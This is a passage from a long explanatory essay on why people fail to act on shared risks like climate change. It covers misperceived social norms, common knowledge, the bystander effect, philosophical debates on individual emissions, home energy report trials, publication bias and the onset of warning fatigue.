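Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, measured how much people underestimate each other's willingness to act on climate change. They interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, which produce 96% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to IZA's *global climate change survey*. Of these people, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. When asked what share of others in their country would say the same, people guessed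 43% on average, according to Our World in Data. Their guesses were too low in every country.

If many respondents exaggerated, the 43% that people guessed might be a better forecast of how many would really pay than the 69% who said they would. The answers are still somewhat informative, since in a separate survey Americans who said yes also gave more real money to a climate charity. People also tend to guess too low when a percentage is large, whatever the subject. But that habit should pull guesses towards 50%, not below it, so it wouldn't by itself explain a guess of 43%.

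Research in the US found the same error about climate policies. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of 6,119 people. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the major climate policies it covered, but 80% to 90% underestimated that support. For example, about 80% supported building renewable energy on public land, but the average guess was 43%, according to Scientific American's *Climate Change Actions Are Far More Popular Than People in U.S. Realize*. Supporters thought they were in the minority, although they outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

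*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) found that political and intellectual elites in the United States and China, like ordinary citizens there, underestimated how many people held pro-climate views. Respondents also tended to assume that others thought as they did. This complicates any claim that expecting others to act makes people act, because people who already want to act will tend to expect others to act too.

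Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. One explanation is that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, so outspoken skeptics seem more numerous than they are.

The size of the error depends on the question, however. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) asked people in 11 countries, including Germany, how many of their fellow citizens believed that humans contribute to climate change. People underestimated the share in every country, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. But when *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, 2026) asked Germans how many others thought that human activity was the primary cause, the typical guess was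 slightly too high. Germans also overestimated support for a carbon tax and for a ban on new petrol and diesel cars. The typical guess on the primary-cause question was close because individual errors cancelled out, and half of the respondents were wrong by 14 points or more.

### Telling people the true figure

If pessimism about others holds people back, correcting it should make them do more. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), by the team behind the 125-country survey, tested this in the United States. In April 2021 the researchers asked 6,000 adults to divide $450 between themselves and a charity that fights global warming, and carried out the decisions of a random few. Before deciding, a third of the participants learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming. Another third learned that 79% think people should try, though Americans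 had guessed 61% on average. The rest learned neither.

Telling people that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming raised their donations by $12, or 4.7%. Telling them that 79% think people should try to fight it raised donations by $16, or 6.3%. The comparison group must have given about $255 on average. Both messages also increased support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. The effects were largest among people who doubted that humans were changing the climate. Without the messages, believers gave $142 more than doubters. Learning that most Americans try to act narrowed that difference by 27%, or about $38.

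This is better evidence than most, because real money was at stake and the figures were true. But participants were giving away money the researchers had offered them, and they decided soon after reading the message. The experiment can't show whether they would have given $16 of their own a month later.

Barnfield and colleagues describe a different experiment, by Mildenberger and Tingley, in which Americans who were told that 98% of people in China believe global warming is happening were more willing for their country to sign a climate accord with China. The case for conditional cooperation is especially clear in an agreement between two countries, which does little good if the other side ignores it.

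The newer experiments outside the United States are less encouraging. Barnfield and colleagues recruited 2,801 Germans before the 2021 federal election and showed half of them an illustrated summary of polls that found large majorities for climate action. Two weeks later, 2,019 of the participants answered again, and the correction had lasted. Those who had seen the summary estimated public support for climate policies 2 to 3 points higher than the others did. The difference was about 8 points among the third who had most underestimated support for a carbon tax.

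But it changed little else. People who had seen the polls were slightly more likely to think that parliament would pass a carbon tax or a tax on flying, and this effect was gone two weeks later. They did not become more supportive of climate policies themselves, or more likely to say they would fly less, take public transport or switch to a renewable energy supplier. Half of them had looked at the summary for less than half a minute, which may have been too little. People who spent longer on it were more supportive afterwards, but they may have read it closely because they already cared.

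Geiger and colleagues told people in the 11 countries they studied the true share of people who believe humans are causing climate change. This barely affected anything they measured, including people's willingness to change their lifestyle. People may have become slightly more willing to state their opinion (by 0.05 standard deviations), but the data are also consistent with no change.

The American result and the later ones may differ for several reasons. Skeptics responded most in the American experiment, but Geiger and colleagues concentrated on believers because they expected too few skeptics in their samples to study separately. The Germans in the poll experiment had less to learn, since their guesses were already about right on average. The messages also differed, with the Americans learning what others do or think people should do, and participants in the other countries learning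 mainly what others believe or want the government to do. This may matter because conditional cooperators respond to what others contribute, and a neighbor who accepts climate science may still contribute nothing. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

The evidence supports at most a small benefit from correcting people's underestimates of how much others care. The clearest gains were among Americans who were skeptical about climate change or had guessed too low. If pessimism about others were the main thing holding people back, we would expect a much larger benefit.

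### News that everyone hears together

Participants in these experiments read the figures alone. A participant who learns that 69% of people would pay does not learn whether those people know it too. If she thinks they still expect only 43% to pay, and that they are conditional cooperators like her, she should expect them to hold back and may hold back herself. A public announcement would remove this doubt by creating common knowledge.

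*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people coordinate more when knowledge is common than when it is private or shared. Participants could work alone, which was safe, or with a partner, which paid more only if the partner also chose it. Partners learned what they could earn either separately (private knowledge), from a messenger who told them both (shared knowledge), or from a loudspeaker both could hear (common knowledge). More people risked working together after the loudspeaker than after the messenger or the private message.

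Their caution makes sense. Suppose that working alone pays a certain €10, while working together pays each partner €15, but a person who tries to work together and isn't joined gets nothing. Trying is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to join in. After a private message, neither partner can be sure that the other has heard of the opportunity. After the messenger's visit, a participant may know that the partner has heard but wonder whether the partner knows that they have heard too. The loudspeaker removes both doubts because both partners know that everyone can hear it.

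Common knowledge could help people give to a common project, even though giving is a social dilemma in terms of money. Someone who exactly matches others' contributions would give 20 tokens if the other three group members did and nothing if they gave nothing. Four such matchers therefore face a coordination problem, and convincing all of them that the others are willing could be enough to make them contribute. It would not be enough if one member were a free-rider, because the matchers would soon see that member giving nothing.

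AI advisors that warn each user separately would be more like the loudspeaker if people knew that everyone else's advisor was giving the same warning.

Common knowledge can also make people do less. A crowd often helps a stranger in trouble less readily than a single witness would, which psychologists call the bystander effect. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues, 2016) examined situations in which one volunteer is enough and each person would rather someone else did the work. Participants in groups of two or five read about a person in need and were told different things about what the others knew. They were less likely to help when they thought others would feel obliged to. When it was common knowledge that the person needed help, people in groups of five helped less than those in pairs. According to the British Psychological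 Society, the researchers concluded that bystanders act strategically and that the effect is not simply irrational.

Public warnings should therefore work best when a group needs nearly everyone to take part, as in the coordination version of the ten-company example. When people think a few volunteers will be enough, a public warning may give each person a reason to wait. De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, similarly separate cooperation that benefits everyone involved from altruism, in which one person gives something up to help another. Common knowledge alone gives a selfish person no reason for altruism, as in the ten-company social dilemma.

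### When the true figure is discouraging

Accurate information about others can also reduce cooperation. In the example with three matchers and a free-rider, the matchers cut their contributions because they saw what everyone had given. If they had kept believing that all four were giving 10 tokens, they would have kept giving 10 themselves.

An experiment by Toby Bolsen and colleagues (2014), which Barnfield and colleagues describe, shows how this might work outside the laboratory. They told some Americans that only a small minority believed humans were causing climate change and would consider measures such as driving smaller cars. These participants became less willing to act and less convinced that acting would help. Often, telling people that a majority would act had no effect, so discouraging news seems to have had more effect than encouraging news. The discouraging figure was false,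 but participants couldn't have known that, and a true one would probably have had the same effect.

True figures are often discouraging. In Barnfield and colleagues' survey, 28% of Germans agreed with banning new petrol and diesel cars by 2030, while the typical guess of that share was 33%. For a carbon tax, the figures were 41% and 47%. An honest advisor that reported these results would lower many users' estimates of public support. It would also have to mention that concern about climate change had recently fallen in many wealthy countries. Similarly, an executive who learns from an honest advisor that rival AI companies are training new models on schedule has less reason to pause than one who hopes they have stopped.

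The best evidence that this risk may be modest comes from the American donation experiment. Participants who had guessed too high did not give less after learning the true figure. Their donations rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. However, the figure they learned was still a large majority, 62% or 79% of Americans. Someone who learns that only one person in ten is making an effort may react differently.

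## Why people think their own share makes no difference

Someone who expects most others to do their part may still do nothing, because one more contribution would barely change the total. Similar excuses can rest on different ideas. A driver may think that the carbon dioxide from one trip is too little to matter. A witness to an accident may think that somebody else has already called an ambulance. A committee member who helped pass a harmful measure may feel only a fraction of the blame, because others voted for it too.

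An advisor would have to answer each of them differently, because the driver may be wrong about the size of an effect, the witness is guessing about other people, and the committee member may have all the facts right.

### Waiting for somebody else

In the 1960s the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched a murder in New York without helping. The report was inaccurate, as the textbook chapter *Bystander Apathy* explains, but it led Darley and Latané to run the experiment in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put New York University students alone in small rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. One participant mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Every voice the students heard was a recording. Some students believed that only they were listening, and others that one or four more people could hear.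 They had no way to find out whether anyone else had acted.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Sought help before the voice was cut off | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when more people could. Darley and Latané also suggested that witnesses expect to share any blame, or assume that someone is already helping, and their experiment can't separate these explanations. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had made no difference to what they did, so people may not notice how others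 influence them.

The victim was harmed less than the table suggests. If each of five listeners independently has a 31% chance of acting in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. The main harm was that help came later. But if the emergency had required all five to act, the chance would have been 0.31⁵, or about 0.3%. Behavior that delays help for a seizure victim by a minute could therefore be disastrous when nearly everyone has to take part.

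Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, an attacker was present, or the bystanders knew each other. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, half the participants who were alone helped a woman threatened by a small, thin man, but only 6% helped when another person sat with them. When the attacker was large and strong, the figures were 44% and 40%, according to the British Psychological Society. Danger makes it obvious that help is needed, and a second person may be useful in a fight. Slow collective harms are rarely so obvious, so people may be more likely to wait for others to act, though these experiments did not test such harms.

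### Sharing the blame

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money if they agreed to the killing of laboratory mice. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member agreed, eight mice died. People in groups were significantly more likely to agree.

The rule greatly reduces what a refusal achieves. If half of all people would agree to the killing, the chance that a member's seven partners all refuse is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. The member's own refusal saves the eight mice only in that case, so it saves an average of 8/128, or one-sixteenth, of a mouse, whereas someone who refuses when deciding alone saves a whole one. All eight members refuse in only one group in 256, so nearly every group kills its mice even though half of its members may object.

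In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech reported that people were more likely to agree to have mice killed when they thought their own choice had less chance of deciding the outcome. They argued that this belief gives people an excuse, because they don't feel responsible for what happens. But someone who cares about the mice and calculates correctly would also be more willing to take the money in a group. Deciding in a group makes each refusal less useful and also spreads the blame, so the experiment can't show how much each effect contributed.

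An older and much smaller experiment comes closer to isolating blame. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let students choose either $5 each for themselves and a stranger, or $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. About a quarter chose the unequal split. In another version, two students each chose, and the stranger got $1 only if both picked the unequal split. About two-thirds picked it. Either student could have guaranteed the stranger $5 by refusing, so neither could claim that refusing would make no difference. Each version had only about 20 deciders, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But if people mainly want to avoid feeling guilty, more accurate information about their effect won't change their behavior much.

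### Does one Sunday drive do any harm?

Philosophers have argued for years about whether the driver's excuse is true. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, surveyed the moral principles that might forbid a Sunday drive for fun in a car that burns a lot of petrol, and concluded that none does. Climate change would happen without the drive, and one car is not enough to cause it. He thought it might still be better not to drive.

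Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answered that a small chance of doing great harm is enough to make an act wrong. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect is one chicken. With crates of 100, the chance would be 1 in 100 and the expected effect would still be one chicken. Kagan treats overfishing similarly. Taking one extra fish from a lake will probably make no difference, but it might make the stock collapse.

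Hiller's *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* estimates the expected harm from a 25-mile drive. Hiller starts from the philosopher John Nolt's estimate that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people. From this he calculates that each kilogram of carbon dioxide causes an expected 0.43 hours of serious harm. The drive emits 14.1 kilograms, so it causes about 6 hours of expected harm, which he compares to ruining someone's afternoon. He says this is equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 risk of ruining a life, counting a life as about 25,000 days.

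The result depends heavily on the first estimate. In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler calculated that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100, counting only deaths from temperature. At that rate, the same drive has about a 1 in 314,000 chance of causing a death, an expected loss of roughly two hours of life. Both results are small but not zero. Hiller also uses the average harm per kilogram instead of the harm from one additional kilogram because, he argues, nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are.

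Julia Nefsky argued against this reasoning in 2011, saying that the boundary of a harm may be vague, so that no single act takes the outcome across it. The blog Philosophy, et cetera defended Kagan in 2013, arguing that if many acts together do harm, either many of them do a little each or a few of them do a lot, and the expected harm of a single act is about the same in both cases.

Nefsky's later objection, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares Ms. Lavish, who drives for fun most Sundays and flies away for weekends, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. Suppose one of Green's trips emits exactly as much as one of Lavish's and gives as much pleasure, so the expected harm is the same. If that harm is enough to make Lavish's drive wrong, Green's is wrong too, which Nefsky finds too strict. If it is too small to make Green's drive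 wrong, Lavish may drive as she likes, which Nefsky finds too lax. Hiller accepts the strict conclusion that even ordinary activities in a carbon-based economy are wrong.

Nefsky also considers the philosopher Mark Budolfson's claim that one person's chance of doing harm is practically zero. Budolfson argues that even if Lavish's trip pushed emissions over a threshold, somebody else's would have done so a fraction of a second later. John Broome replied that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny delay can change a storm. Nefsky points out that a delay could as easily make the storm milder. She thinks a better reply is that global emissions may one day peak. If the peak fell exactly on a threshold, one fewer drive would have kept the world below it.

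She calls this coincidence highly unlikely, but that alone doesn't defeat Kagan's argument, which already multiplies a tiny chance by a very large harm. Warming also depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide that people ever emit. If emissions eventually stop, skipping a drive may permanently lower that total, unless someone else emits the difference. The expected-harm argument therefore seems right about the size of the effect, even if Nefsky is right that it is a poor guide to what people owe each other.

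However, this calculation gives only people who care about strangers a reason to stay home. If six hours of harm are spread evenly over eight billion people, the driver's share is about three millionths of a second, so the calculation doesn't support Greenblatt's argument that self-interest is enough.

### Telling people that they count

Perceived efficacy is the belief that one's own action, or one's group's action, will affect the outcome. People can underestimate their effect. In *Illusions of efficacy* (1989), the psychologist Norbert Kerr found that people in larger groups thought their own contributions mattered less, even when the rules of the game made them matter just as much as in smaller groups. An honest advisor could correct this kind of error.

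Surveys consistently find that people who believe action will help are more willing to act, but people may play down their influence to justify doing nothing. Experiments avoid this problem, and several have raised people's stated intentions to act. Philipp Jugert and colleagues (2016) found that emphasizing what a group could achieve for the environment made its members more confident in their own ability to help, which in turn strengthened their intention to act. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing in *Why it is so hard to teach people they can make a difference* (2022) that a sense of efficacy about climate change does not come mainly from reasoning about facts.

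Studies that measured what people did are less encouraging:

- Before American state elections in 2010, Alan Gerber and colleagues showed voters different polls of the same race, some of them close and some not. Voters who saw a close poll came to expect a closer result, but were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect (*One in a Million*, 2020).
- Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood added scientific evidence that a charity's program worked to its fundraising letters. Overall, this changed neither how many people gave nor how much. Among recent donors, those who had given a lot before became more likely to give, and those who had given little gave less (*The effect of effectiveness*, 2017).
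- One of the eleven messages in the 63-country climate experiment described past successes of collective action, such as the recovery of the ozone layer. Like the other ten, it did not make people plant more trees.

However, people do seem more willing to give when they can see the effect. Cynthia Cryder, George Loewenstein and Howard Seltman (2013) found that people were more willing to contribute to a fundraising campaign when it was close to its target, partly because they felt their gift would achieve more. A campaign can show donors how close it is to its target, but a country's emissions have no comparable end point.

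Gerber and colleagues also found that voters greatly overestimated the chance of a very close election. An honest advisor who corrected them would make them think their own vote mattered less.

### When the belief is correct

Sometimes a person's restraint changes nothing, or almost nothing. In the laboratory game with a €120 target, a player with €40 could not reach the target if the other five had paid nothing. Philosophy, et cetera's *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) argues that someone in this position has no reason to make a futile gesture, and that the others are at fault.

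Rules can have the same effect. The European Union caps emissions from power stations and flights within Europe, and companies trade permits under the cap. A family that takes the train instead of flying frees permits for other companies to use. The EU now cancels some surplus permits, so the saving is not entirely lost, but the family's effect on total emissions may be much smaller than its flight's emissions suggest. Similarly, if a skipper leaves part of a national fishing quota uncaught, another boat may catch it. Hiller accepts that if an individual's choice made no difference to total emissions, at least someone who judges acts by their consequences would have no objection to it.

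*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2020) recounts Budolfson's argument that if shops and wholesalers keep enough spare stock to absorb small changes in demand, a shopper may have good reason to think that a purchase is far from triggering anything. The expected harm of the purchase is then below the average, so Kagan's calculation works only for people who don't know how close they are to triggering an effect.

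Kagan considers a shopper who learns from a completely reliable source that 66 other people will buy chickens that day. The butcher will order two crates whether the total is 66 or 67, so buying one more chicken does no harm, and Kagan accepts that his argument no longer condemns it. A sufficiently well-informed AI advisor could tell every shopper the same thing. All 67 would correctly learn that their own purchase made no difference, although if 18 of them had stayed away together, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer.

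## Household energy and water reports: how much they save

A family that uses less electricity can see the result on its own bill, whereas a shopper who buys one less chicken can seldom tell whether it changed anything. In 2008 an American company called Opower began mailing households home energy reports, which were regular letters about their electricity use. Recipients got personal information month after month, much as the user of an AI advisor would. Utilities randomly left some customers out, so researchers could measure the letters' effect.

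### A letter about the neighbors

The first page of each letter compares the household's recent electricity use with that of 100 neighbors in similar homes. The second suggests ways for that household to save, so a family that uses a lot of power in summer is more likely to get tips on efficient air conditioners. Utilities pay for the letters mainly because many states require them to save energy. J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary from a research network that specializes in randomized trials, reports that 6.2 million households were getting the letters in 2012.

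In *Social norms and energy conservation*, Allcott (2011) analyzed trials with about 600,000 households and found that home energy reports reduced electricity use by an average of 2.0%. The tenth of households that had used the most electricity cut their use by 6.3%, and the tenth that had used the least cut theirs by 0.3%.

On average, frugal households did not increase their energy use after learning that their neighbors used more, although accurate news about others can discourage saving. Opower had tried to prevent such increases by adding ratings that praised low users, but Allcott found that the ratings made no significant difference.

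Households saved little energy on average, even though using less lowered their bills. In some of the longest-running programs, the average saving was about 0.6 kilowatt-hours a day, the amount an old 60-watt bulb uses in ten hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth about $22 a year, so a family that ignored the reports lost very little money.

### When the letters stopped

Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 households in Opower's three oldest programs. After about two years, the utilities stopped sending reports to a random third of the recipients and kept sending them to the rest. The table shows how many kilowatt-hours a day each group saved compared with households that never received a report. Average use was 30 to 32 kilowatt-hours a day.

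| Program | Second year of letters | Next two to three years, letters stopped | Next two to three years, letters continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Midwest | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Northwest | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Southwest | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.01 |

Once the letters stopped, the savings faded by 10% to 20% a year, and at that pace they would disappear in five to ten years. Households that kept getting letters saved 50% to 60% more than those that didn't.

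Daily meter readings from one of the utilities showed how the savings built up. Households cut their use within days of each of the first four letters, then began using more again. Those that got a letter every three months would have lost their latest savings in just over three months, but the next letter arrived first. After the fourth letter, both the cuts and the rebounds were much smaller.

Allcott and Rogers conclude that the early letters worked mainly as reminders, because households began returning to their old usage within two weeks, whereas people who had learned a useful fact would have kept using it. Some of the new habits lasted when the letters were repeated. Few families made large purchases. In one program, 48 of every 1,000 recipients joined the utility's schemes for improvements such as efficient appliances and insulation, compared with 44 of every 1,000 other households.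 The extra participation explained less than 2% of the electricity saved.

### Why the first results were too high

By February 2013, utilities had started 111 of these trials, with 8.6 million households. Opower shared the results of every trial, including those that failed. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used them to check whether the first ten trials predicted the results of the rest. The first ten reduced energy use by an average of 1.7% in their first year. The next 101 reduced it by 1.26%, and the 46 that started after January 2012 reduced it by only 1.05%.

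Each trial measured its own effect correctly, but the utilities that went first were unusual. Many started with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut. Areas with richer and more environmentally minded residents adopted the program earlier and responded more. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked. Their customers responded less, perhaps because they trusted the company less.

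Allcott tried to correct for such differences using data on the households in the first ten trials, including their income, education and type of heating. The corrected predictions were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. Even data on the utilities explained less than a third of the decline.

He also predicted that sending the letters nationwide would save $1.45 billion of the $138 billion that households spent on electricity each year, or about 1%, half the 2011 average. The idea for the letters came from an experiment in which researchers hung comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb. The effect there was three to six times as large as in Opower's first ten trials. Early evidence about AI advisors could mislead in the same way if the first people to ask them about collective risks are the ones most willing to act.

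The letters also saved considerably less in Germany than in the United States. *Social norms and energy conservation beyond the US* (Andor, Gerster and colleagues, 2020) reports a large randomized German trial in which savings were less than 1%. A typical German household uses about 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with about 11,000 in the American trials, so even the same percentage cut would have saved far less electricity per letter. In a conference version of the paper, Andor and colleagues put the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide at around $500 in Germany, compared with as little as $25 in the United States. The published paper recommends sending letters only to groups that respond strongly.

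### Advice, an appeal and a comparison

A home energy report combines tips with a comparison to neighbors' use, which makes it hard to know which part works. Ferraro and Price (2013), in *Using Non-Pecuniary Strategies to Influence Behavior*, separated the effects in a trial with more than 100,000 households near Atlanta during a drought in 2007. One group received a sheet of tips for saving water. A second received the tips and a letter asking them to save water for everyone's sake. A third received the tips, the letter and a comparison with their neighbors' use.

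The tips alone saved about 1% or less, the appeal raised the saving to a little under 3%, and the comparison with neighbors raised it to nearly 5%. The appeal, the message most like a warning about a shared danger, had less effect than the comparison. In Cape Town, messages sent with water bills saved about 1%.

The comparison worked best on heavy users, who respond least to the price of water. Its effect weakened over time, as with the energy letters. By the summer of 2010, homes whose occupants had moved out since the letters showed no detectable saving, so the letters probably changed people's habits, or things they took with them, rather than the plumbing.

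Faster information may save more. Andor, Goette and colleagues tested two ways of saving water in the shower with about 1,000 participants. Reports that compared people with others reduced the water used per shower by 9.4%, and a display that showed consumption while the water was running reduced it by 28.8%. The display lets people turn off the tap at once, whereas a letter arrives weeks after the shower. These percentages cover only showers, so if showers account for a fifth of a household's water, the two methods saved about 1.9% and 5.8% of the total, which is close to the results near Atlanta.

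### How publication bias inflates an average

Researchers are more likely to write up a trial that found an effect than one that found none, and journals are more likely to publish it. This publication bias raises the average published effect, especially when trials are small.

The Opower data allow a rough calculation of how much a small study can overstate the saving. Suppose a letter really saves 1.3%. The standard deviation of electricity use between homes is about half the average. Past use predicts 86% of that variation, which leaves a standard deviation of about 19% of average use. If a researcher sends letters to 150 households and compares them with 150 others, chance will typically move the measured saving by about 2.2 percentage points in either direction. The result will be statistically significant only if the measured saving is at least 4.2%, more than three times the true figure.

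About one such trial in eleven would pass that test, and those that did would show an average saving of about 5%. A reader who saw only those trials would find many honestly run experiments with similar results, all around four times too high. The average Opower trial sent letters to more than 50,000 households, so chance typically moved its result by only 0.18 percentage points.

A simple average of percentages makes the problem worse. If the reported saving is 5% in each of ten trials with 300 households and 1.3% in one trial with 100,000, the average of the eleven results is 4.7%. Counting every household equally gives 1.4%.

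The percentages may not measure the same thing. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, in *RCTs to Scale* (2022), report that the average nudge by two American government units got 1.4 percentage points more people to do something, such as sign up for a program. About 17% would have done it anyway, so this is an increase of 8%. That looks like a much bigger success than Opower's 1.3%, but Opower's figure measures electricity saved rather than the number of people who acted.

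### What the syntheses found

Reviewers try to solve this by converting each result to a common scale and giving large trials more weight. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) excluded trials that offered money and combined the rest, which had about 3.1 million observations. The average effect while a program lasted was 0.093 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen household in a program would behave better for the climate than a randomly chosen household outside one about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

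Nisa and colleagues found no evidence that the benefits continued after the programs ended. Opower's savings faded slowly, possibly because it had written to its customers for two years, while shorter programs may not last long enough to create habits. Changes in how choices are presented had the largest average effect, though researchers had tried them on only a few kinds of behavior. Paul Stern, a psychologist who has long studied household energy use, objected in the same journal that the most successful programs combine information with money and practical help, so a review that excludes money will underestimate what is possible.

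Magnus Bergquist and colleagues looked at the same question more broadly in *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (2023). They combined ten earlier reviews covering 430 studies and reported results before and after correcting for publication bias. DellaVigna and Linos made a similar comparison for nudges in general, between published academic trials and all 126 trials run by two government units on 23 million people. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a large review of nudges in 2022, and Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed its data that year with stronger corrections for publication bias.

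| Review | Average in published studies | Corrected average, or average in large trials |
|---|---|---|
| Bergquist and colleagues, climate-related behavior | 0.31 standard deviations | 0.18 after correction (about 7 percentage points); about 2 points in trials with more than 9,000 people |
| DellaVigna and Linos, nudges | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 points in government trials |
| Mertens and colleagues, reanalyzed by Maier and colleagues, nudges | 0.43 standard deviations | 0.04, possibly zero |

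DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between academic and government results to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. Bergquist and colleagues suggest another reason large trials find smaller effects. Small trials often recruit volunteers and talk to them face to face, while large ones mail a letter to people who never asked for it. If so, part of the difference is real, because personal contact with willing people works better.

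Some nudges work even though the corrected average from Maier and colleagues is near zero. That average mixes many methods, and the energy letters have saved electricity in well over a hundred large trials. But a warning's effect is probably several times smaller than published trials of similar messages suggest.

Bergquist and colleagues found that financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked best, and education and feedback worst. In *A multi-country meta-analysis on the role of behavioural change* (2021), Tarun Khanna and colleagues reviewed 122 studies from 25 countries. They also found that financial incentives tended to reduce household energy use more than other methods did, and that well-chosen combinations did better than single measures. They estimated that such programs could avoid about 0.35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year worldwide, less than 1% of the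 fossil emissions projected for 2026.

### The price rise that would save as much

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price. Allcott calculated that the letters' 2.0% saving matched the immediate effect of raising the price of electricity by 11% to 20%, which implies an elasticity between 0.18 and 0.10. At the same elasticities, the 1.31% average saving across all 111 trials is equivalent to a price rise of about 7% to 13%. Near Atlanta, a 5% water saving would have required a price rise of roughly 12% to 17%, assuming a typical American household elasticity of 0.3 to 0.4.

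These comparisons somewhat overstate how well the letters work relative to price rises, because people need time to respond to a price. When Illinois towns switched to cheaper electricity suppliers, the price elasticity was about 0.09 in the first six months and 0.27 after two years. At 0.27, a 5% price rise would match a 1.31% saving. But the savings from letters also grow with time. Households in the oldest programs that kept getting them saved about 3%, which would take a lasting price rise of about 11% to match. *The Impact of Behavioral Science Experiments on Energy Policy* (2016) adds that the response to price varies greatly between settings, so these equivalents are approximate.

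For small reductions in energy use, a well-designed letter can work as well as a tax. A carbon tax of $50 a tonne would add about 2 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour that causes 0.4 kilograms of emissions, raising a 17-cent price by roughly 12%. Households would cut their use by 1% to 2% at first and about 3% after two years, similar to the reductions from the letters in the early programs. The letters also provoke far less opposition.

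But a government can double a tax to save more energy, while a second letter in the same week would hardly double the saving. A carbon tax also makes coal power more expensive than wind or solar power, so it reduces emissions even from families that never change their habits.

Prices and information can also strengthen each other. When a Connecticut utility raised its prices for a few hours at a time, households that received only notice of the increase cut their electricity use by 0% to 7%. Those that also had a display showing how much electricity they were using cut their use by 8% to 22%.

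## Warning fatigue and repeated alerts

Home energy letters kept saving electricity for years, but households got one a month at most. Other warnings come far more often. A phone may show several in an afternoon, and the software in a clinic may show a doctor twenty in a working day. People tend to respond to such warnings less and less. The usual name for this is warning fatigue, but the term covers four different problems:

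- Habituation: someone who has seen the same signal many times stops taking it in.
- Loss of trust: someone notices the warning but doubts it, because earlier ones were false alarms.
- Overload: someone gets more warnings than they have time to judge.
- Weariness: someone notices the warning and believes it, but is tired of the effort of acting on it.

A brighter warning may help people who no longer notice it, but it will do little for people who are tired of staying at home.

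### Security warnings on computers and phones

People begin to habituate to warnings quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings, and reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply after only the second exposure.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people for five days. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and saw 40 warnings four times each. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, with a symbol, a red background, or an animation that made the warning wobble or grow. Participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered after a night without warnings, and it faded more slowly for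 the varied warnings.

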